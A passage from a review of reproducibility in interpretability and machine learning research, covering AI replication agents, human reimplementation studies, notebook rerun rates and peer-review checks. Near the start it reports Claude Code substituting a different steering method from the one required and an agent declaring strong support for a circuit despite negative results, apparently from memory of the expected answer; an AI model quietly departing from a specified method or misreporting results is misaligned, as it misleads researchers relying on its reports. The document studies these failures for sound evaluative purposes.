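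Three human experts scored the attempts on data use, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist, a system with instructions and working code for 32 interpretability methods, scored between 83 and 92 per cent, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code. In one experiment, Mechanist used the required steering method, while Claude Code substituted another. Claude Code also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist chose one by testing on separate data. A reader who saw only that "steering" had failed would not know which method was used or how its strength was chosen.

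These scores measure how well the systems carried out the experiments. An attempt could score well on analysis while disagreeing with the original paper if it explained the difference plausibly. That is a sensible way to grade a replicator, but the scores don't show how many of the 16 claims held up.

### Matching an answer that is already published

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) graded an agent by whether it reached the published conclusions of six circuit analyses, including IOI. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components and had to work out what each one did. It proposed hypotheses, ran experiments with tools built on TransformerLens, and revised its ideas, making about 14 tool calls per component. A second language model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

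The agent's results looked competitive with the human analyses, although they rarely matched perfectly. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go did about as well. When the researchers asked Claude, the model behind the agent, about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

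The memory was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For a less famous circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent that declared strong support for an IOI circuit with negative performance may also have known the expected conclusion.

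To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones:

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy on IOI fell substantially when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so the systems were using the evidence. It hardly changed at lower values, either because the systems filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern in the real results was still detectable despite the noise. This test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

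A mismatch with the published answer can also be misleading. An earlier paper had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label might still describe what the head does on IOI prompts, but a grader who treated it as the right answer would have marked down a reasonable observation.

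As a partial remedy, they propose a test that needs no published answer. It swaps weights between two attention heads, first those that determine which tokens a head attends to and then those that determine what it outputs, and measures how much the model's predictions change. Heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. The researchers then score a grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads are more interchangeable with heads in their own group than with heads in other groups. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28.

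The score can compare groupings of heads but doesn't check the description of each group, so an agent could put the right heads together and still be wrong about what they do. On a task about coloured objects, the published grouping scored only 0.02, so either those heads have less distinct roles than reported or swapping weights is a poor test of them.

### Replication by people

Second Look Research runs a fellowship for people to replicate published research. They have plenty to do that a checklist would not cover. Nanda's SAE replication found an unexplained direction shared by the encoder vectors, and Gupta and colleagues found the ROME error only after asking why a few edits were so large. Neither discovery began with code failing to run. But such work is slow. Bai and colleagues' judges needed more than three hours for a typical human-written repository, even though they had a list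 of questions and did not have to write a new implementation.

Lan and colleagues want review to continue in public after a paper appears, with researchers examining one another's experiments and gradually developing guidelines from what they find. Much of the checking that has worked so far happened this way, including the correction of the Gated SAE paper's formula and Jacopin's partial withdrawal of his own replication. But these corrections are scattered across comment threads, later papers and notes on web pages, so someone who downloads the original code may never see them. A public record attached to each result would make its corrections easier to find.

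Guidelines are the more contentious part of the proposal, because a field that standardises early may standardise the wrong thing. A rule for training SAEs adopted in January 2024 could easily have required ghost grads, which Anthropic had dropped by April. Requiring a single ablation would also prevent researchers from studying questions that need other ablations. Lan and colleagues' process partly addresses this objection by letting the guidelines change with the evidence. However, circuits scored under different editions of the guidelines could not be compared directly unless each score was reported with the edition, library version and settings used to produce it.

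## Which helps a second team most: code, prose or mathematics?

Reporting the settings behind a score helps a second team only if it can also learn how the method works from the code, prose or equations. Researchers have measured how useful some of these are, but the large studies cover machine learning in general and mostly older papers, so their results apply to interpretability only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for findings about one particular trained network, because a second team cannot rebuild that network from any description.

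### 255 papers without the authors' code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports Edward Raff's attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017. He worked without the original code and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims, with some leeway on the size of an effect. If a paper claimed a method was 700 times faster, 300 times was close enough. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

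Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which of them were related to success. (Pseudocode, in the table, is an outline of a program written for people to read. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate.)

| Feature of the paper | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Raff needed one reading to implement it | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| Two or three readings | 70 of 78 (90%) |
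| Four or five readings | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| Six or more readings | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters stated | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| Hyperparameters not stated | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| No pseudocode | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| Terse list of steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Ordinary pseudocode | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| Pseudocode close to real code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Authors released code | 92 of 136 (68%) |
| Authors did not release code | 70 of 119 (59%) |

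The number of times a paper was read, which Raff calls readability, had the strongest relationship with success. That relationship is partly circular, because a paper that is hard to implement will be read more often. Stated hyperparameters are better evidence, since anyone can check whether a paper gives them.

Pseudocode written as a terse list did badly because its steps tend to refer to other parts of the paper, so the reader has to keep jumping between them. Papers with no pseudocode had to explain the method in prose, and good prose was enough. Papers with more tables also did better, while graphs made no significant difference. Raff suspects that a table gives the second team an exact number to aim for. For the rhyme experiments, Jacopin had interactive figures but no baseline probabilities to compare with his own.

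Releasing code made no significant difference, although the success rate was nine percentage points higher for papers with released code. Raff's selection rule may have widened that gap. If he gave up on a difficult paper and looked at its code, he excluded it from the sample, and this could only happen to papers with code.

Correspondence seemed to matter much more. Raff emailed authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder. Correspondence has also helped in interpretability. Nanda learned from the original authors which part of their data shuffling he had to preserve, and a reader's question led to the correction of the Gated SAE formula.

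All of this comes from one person, who was mostly writing a library of statistical methods. Some of the algorithms were so well known that he could also consult lecture notes. Only one of the 255 papers was mainly about feature importance, the category closest to interpretability.

### Why more equations went with failure

Raff succeeded less often with papers that had more equations per page. His data supported the explanation that such papers are harder to read, but not that they describe harder algorithms. Papers he could implement after one reading averaged 2.25 equations per page. The other three groups averaged between 3.6 and 3.9 and did not differ significantly, even though their success rates ranged from 90 to 19 per cent. The number of equations is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader will fail to reproduce a paper.

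Raff's count also combines equations that serve different purposes. A programmer can implement an equation that defines an update to a model's weights, but a page of derivation may only explain why the update is a good idea.

His comparison of theoretical and empirical papers has a similar problem. He reproduced 31 of the 84 papers he classed as theory, 66 of the 80 he classed as empirical, and 65 of the 91 in a third class, "balanced". A theory paper counted as balanced if it also discussed practical implementation or fully explained its hyperparameters, so the theory class contains only papers that did neither. The result suggests that proofs can't replace practical detail, but gives little reason to think that mathematics makes a paper harder to reproduce. The number of proofs was not significantly related to whether he succeeded.

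The equations that have helped most in interpretability, such as the ROME update and the Gated SAE formula, were short enough to test on a small case. Compact proofs provide a stricter check, but so far only in very small networks.

Equations can also be incomplete. Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but he remembers unclear notation, missing steps, missing hyperparameters, and loss functions printed without their gradients. Software now calculates gradients automatically, but somebody still has to decide which quantities it should treat as constants, and the instructions for ghost grads only partly specified this.

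### 22 papers with whatever the authors shared

Gundersen and colleagues began with 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They used any code and data the authors had made public, never contacted the authors, and stopped after 40 hours of work on each paper. They rejected eight papers that needed data or hardware they couldn't get.

| Material available | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
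|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data, compared with five of the 15 that shared only data. The sample is small. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The standard for success was also generous because it ignored experiments the team did not finish, so one paper counted as reproduced based on one of its ten experiments.

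Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that the quality of the code's documentation did not seem to matter. They could reproduce results even when parts of the code were missing or nothing indicated which version had produced the results. But only papers that share code can have badly documented code, and nearly all of those papers were reproduced, so such problems were bound to appear mostly among the successes. Poor documentation itself came up only once. The finding is still plausible, since even messy code records choices that the paper omits. The code does have to be readable, though. Two papers supplied only compiled programs, which a person cannot inspect, and the team reproduced neither.

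Problems with data were more damaging. In five cases the dataset described in the paper did not match the version online, and in four the authors had not explained how they split the data for training and testing. All nine cases were in papers that the team failed to reproduce. The equivalent in a circuit experiment would be failing to specify which prompts were used to compute the average activations. The choice of prompts can change the score even when the code is available.

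### Why the two studies do not conflict

Raff found no significant benefit from released code, and Gundersen and colleagues found a large one, because they measured different things. Raff never opened the code, so it could not help him directly. His result shows only that papers with released code were not much easier to implement from the text than papers without it. Gundersen and colleagues used the code, which saved them from guessing what the text left out.

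Raff's 63.5 per cent is more comparable with the 33 per cent for papers with data only, because the attempts behind both figures required new code. The remaining difference has several likely causes. Raff gained experience with similar methods over the years, and his longest successful attempt took four and a half years on and off. Gundersen and colleagues covered a wider range of topics, had a week of working time for each paper and had no help from authors. Raff's success rate was 84 per cent for the 26 papers whose authors replied to him, and 46 per cent for all 50 papers whose authors he emailed. Gundersen and colleagues misread the 84 per cent as a rise from 63.5 per cent after he contacted authors, but the 63.5 per cent already includes those 26 papers.

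Gundersen and colleagues think Raff's estimate of 63.5 per cent is probably too high for machine learning. In his essay *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020), Raff calls it a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he failed. Both could be right, since a specialist with several years to spare should do better than Raff and a newcomer with a week should do worse. Most people who want to check an interpretability paper are closer to the newcomer, so they will usually depend on the code.

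### What happens when someone reruns old notebooks

Shared code may not run. Many researchers share their code as Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and the code's output. The code is divided into cells that the user can run in any order, and the file saves each cell's most recent output. Rerunning a notebook can therefore test whether it finishes and whether it reproduces the saved results.

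Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test, in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, using Python notebooks from GitHub. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested notebooks linked to published research, but ran only those whose listed software they could install. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, chose notebooks from repositories that other users had marked as favourites, and tested only whether they ran.

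| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without an error | Gave the saved results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 | 18.5% | Not tested |

The 4 per cent doesn't measure how many findings are sound, because some notebooks use random numbers and an output can differ from the saved one without changing the conclusion. Pimentel and colleagues also found words such as "homework" in about 22 per cent of the notebooks they collected. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) makes a similar point about prototypes and teaching material, but also reports that only 27 per cent of the Python code in a research archive would run. Coursework is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so many notebooks fail.

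Missing software packages stopped 29 per cent of the runs in the GitHub study, and missing files stopped another 13 per cent. In 15 per cent, the code used a name that no earlier cell had defined, which can result from hidden state. Suppose one cell sets a counter to 0, the next adds 1 and the last prints the total. If the author runs the middle cell twice, the saved output is 2, but anyone who runs the notebook once from top to bottom gets 1. In an interpretability notebook, the repeated cell might edit a model's weights, and every later measurement would then come from a model that running the notebook in order doesn't produce.

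The order of the cells accounts for some of the mismatches. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), the GitHub team later tried several orders and raised the share of notebooks with matching results from 4.90 to 15.04 per cent.

A list of required packages helps only if it is complete. In the GitHub study, 45 per cent of notebooks with such a list failed because a package was missing or would not load, compared with 31 per cent of those without one. For notebooks without a list, Pimentel and colleagues used a large standard collection of scientific software, which often contained the packages needed. But once a notebook runs, a list seems to help it reproduce the original results. In the biomedical study, only one of the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results came with a standard package list, compared with at least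 353 of the 879 that gave identical ones. Lists usually specify versions, and a different version of a package can change a result without causing an error.

In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) tried to repair 443 of the biomedical notebooks automatically. They put the notebooks in containers, which are sealed software environments, and worked out missing packages from the code. This fixed 66.7 per cent of the earlier package failures, but 53.7 per cent of the notebooks still matched their saved outputs poorly. Every container started from Python 3.10, although some notebooks were written for versions as old as 2.7, so the new environment may have caused some of the differences.

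Nguyen and colleagues judged that most failing notebooks could be repaired, and used a language model to replace missing data files with invented ones. In one tutorial, an invented file was enough for all 24 cells to run. Such a repair can help someone learn what the code does, but the output is not evidence for a research finding because it comes from made-up data.

### The Lucid notebooks

Lucid, a library for visualising what the parts of an image classifier respond to, is an example of this decay in interpretability. It accompanied work in Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles, and one of Lucid's notebooks reproduces results from the article *Feature Visualization*. Readers could run the notebooks in a web browser through Google Colab, a free service, without installing anything.

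Lucid was written for version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, and does not support version 2, according to its README. The README gives Colab users a command for switching back to version 1, and the setup cell of Lucid's tutorial notebook includes it. But Colab dropped TensorFlow 1 in August 2022, and the command no longer works, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*. In *Tensorflow 1 is unsupported in Colab*, Reza_shafiloo posted the error that another old notebook produced.

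The Lucid tutorial will therefore probably stop at its setup cell if someone runs it in Colab today. The *Feature Visualization* notebook will probably fail too, because it needs the same library. These predictions are based on the documentation and on what happened to other TensorFlow 1 notebooks, since nobody seems to have published a test of these two.

For a while, users could get around the problem by installing TensorFlow 1.15 themselves. A user in *installing tensorflow 1 x on google colab december 2022* (2022) writes that one line had been enough to install it the week before. The installation log shows a package built for Python 3.7, so a Python upgrade on Colab would explain why that line stopped working. The original authors are unlikely to fix the notebooks. Ecosyste.ms' index entry *tensorflow/lucid* lists the project's repository as archived, with no changes since February 2023.

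A reader with an old version of Python could probably still run the notebooks on another computer, and someone has adapted a copy of Lucid to TensorFlow 2. But the adapted copy is partly new code, so if it produces a different picture, the adaptation could be the cause. Even a notebook that won't run shows which layer its author chose and how many steps the program took.

Written descriptions last longer than code. Raff found no relationship between a paper's age and his chance of reproducing it, although most of the papers he tried dated from after 2000. A description that was complete in 1984 is still complete, while Lucid's notebooks lost their free host within about five years.

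### Rerun the code or write it again?

Miller, who led the 2024 study of faithfulness scores, thinks rerunning open code is usually straightforward but reimplementing it exactly is more valuable. Someone who rewrites an experiment has to understand every line, which makes them much more likely to notice bugs and poor design choices. In his experience, many AI safety papers have important flaws of this kind that nobody notices. He says few people do this work because it takes a great deal of time and often brings little reward. He did it mainly because he was building a software library.

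Another reason Raff leaves the authors' code alone is that he thinks a paper should convey what its authors learned. In his view, if nobody can get the result without their code, the paper may have missed what made the method work. The code may also contain bugs that happen to improve the results.

These are good arguments for reimplementation, but the notebook studies suggest that reruns are harder than Miller assumes, at least when the code is a few years old. Reruns also find faults that reading misses. Versions of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run a project's code agreed with human judges much less often than the full version did. New code also has new bugs, and Miller's own library contained the objective that crashed in all of Mahale's searches.

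A team that reimplements a method from its paper can also miss a serious error. If a team had rebuilt ROME this way, it would have used the correct equation, got almost exactly the published score on GPT-2 XL, and reported a successful reproduction without learning that the released code was wrong.

A second team can get most of the benefits of both approaches by first writing its own version from the text and then opening the original code. Even if the final scores agree, it should compare intermediate values in the two versions, such as the edited weights or the average activations. This takes more work than either check alone, so it makes most sense for methods that many other researchers use.

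### Checking results when the code is private

Code can help a second team only if it is released. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined papers accepted by five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Between 40 and 50 per cent had public code, depending on the conference, and the share fell at all five in 2025. Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without, although this doesn't show that sharing code caused the difference.

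Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that if conferences can't enforce reproducibility, they should at least make results easier to verify. They propose two checks during peer review:

- **Experiment logs.** Authors submit the records that their software kept during training and testing, and reviewers check that these are consistent with the paper.
- **Recalculated scores.** Authors submit the model's raw outputs along with the short program that turned them into scores. A reviewer runs the program and compares the results with the published numbers.

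In a trial with five experienced reviewers, the second check took about five minutes for a short program and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. The published paper would include a rating for each check.

Publishing raw outputs could work well for parts of interpretability. For a circuit, these would be the logit differences of the circuit and the full model on every prompt. A reviewer could then see at once whether "87 per cent" was a ratio of averages or an average of ratios, and how much the results varied between prompts. A company could publish the equivalent for a steering experiment on a private model without releasing the weights.

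However, the checks start too late to catch many of the errors that have mattered. A reviewer who has only the outputs can't tell whether the program ablated nodes or edges, or whether the averages came from seven prompts or 700. ROME's released code would have passed both checks, because it did produce the published scores. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that authors could forge the files, and that a good rating would not guarantee that the underlying method or data was sound.

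Others want stricter rules. Gundersen and colleagues suggest that conferences should expect code and data by default and might reject papers whose authors have no good reason to withhold them. Some conferences, such as VLDB, already require code. Hicsonmez and colleagues make a strong argument against commercial secrecy, which is that hiding the code gains a company only a little time if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. They also cite Drummond's objection that compulsory code would reduce the judging of papers to narrow technical criteria.

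Requiring code would help a second team more than requiring logs would, since the team could produce the logs itself. But it would not make the paper any clearer, and on Raff's evidence a team that has to work from the paper needs stated settings and a complete explanation in one place. The kinds of material also differ in which errors they let a second team find:

| What the second team uses | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
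|---|---|---|
| Original code and data, rerun | Missing files, unrecorded settings, published numbers that the code does not produce | A bug that gives the same wrong answer each time |
| A notebook's saved outputs | Hidden state, changes caused by newer software | An error already present when the author saved the outputs |
| Prose, reimplemented | Choices the authors left out, results that depend on a quirk of their code | A bug in the original code that barely changes the main score |
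| An equation, worked through on a small case | Wrong formulas, ambiguous wording, code that contradicts the formula | Choices outside the equation, such as prompts, seeds and training schedules |
| Paper and code, compared line by line | Paper-code discrepancies | A mistake that appears in both, a program that will not run |
| Logs and raw outputs | Misreported numbers, mistakes in calculating the score | The wrong ablation, unsuitable data, forged files |
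| A proof about the network's weights | A claim about accuracy that the weights do not support | A good explanation that nobody has yet found a way to use in a proof |
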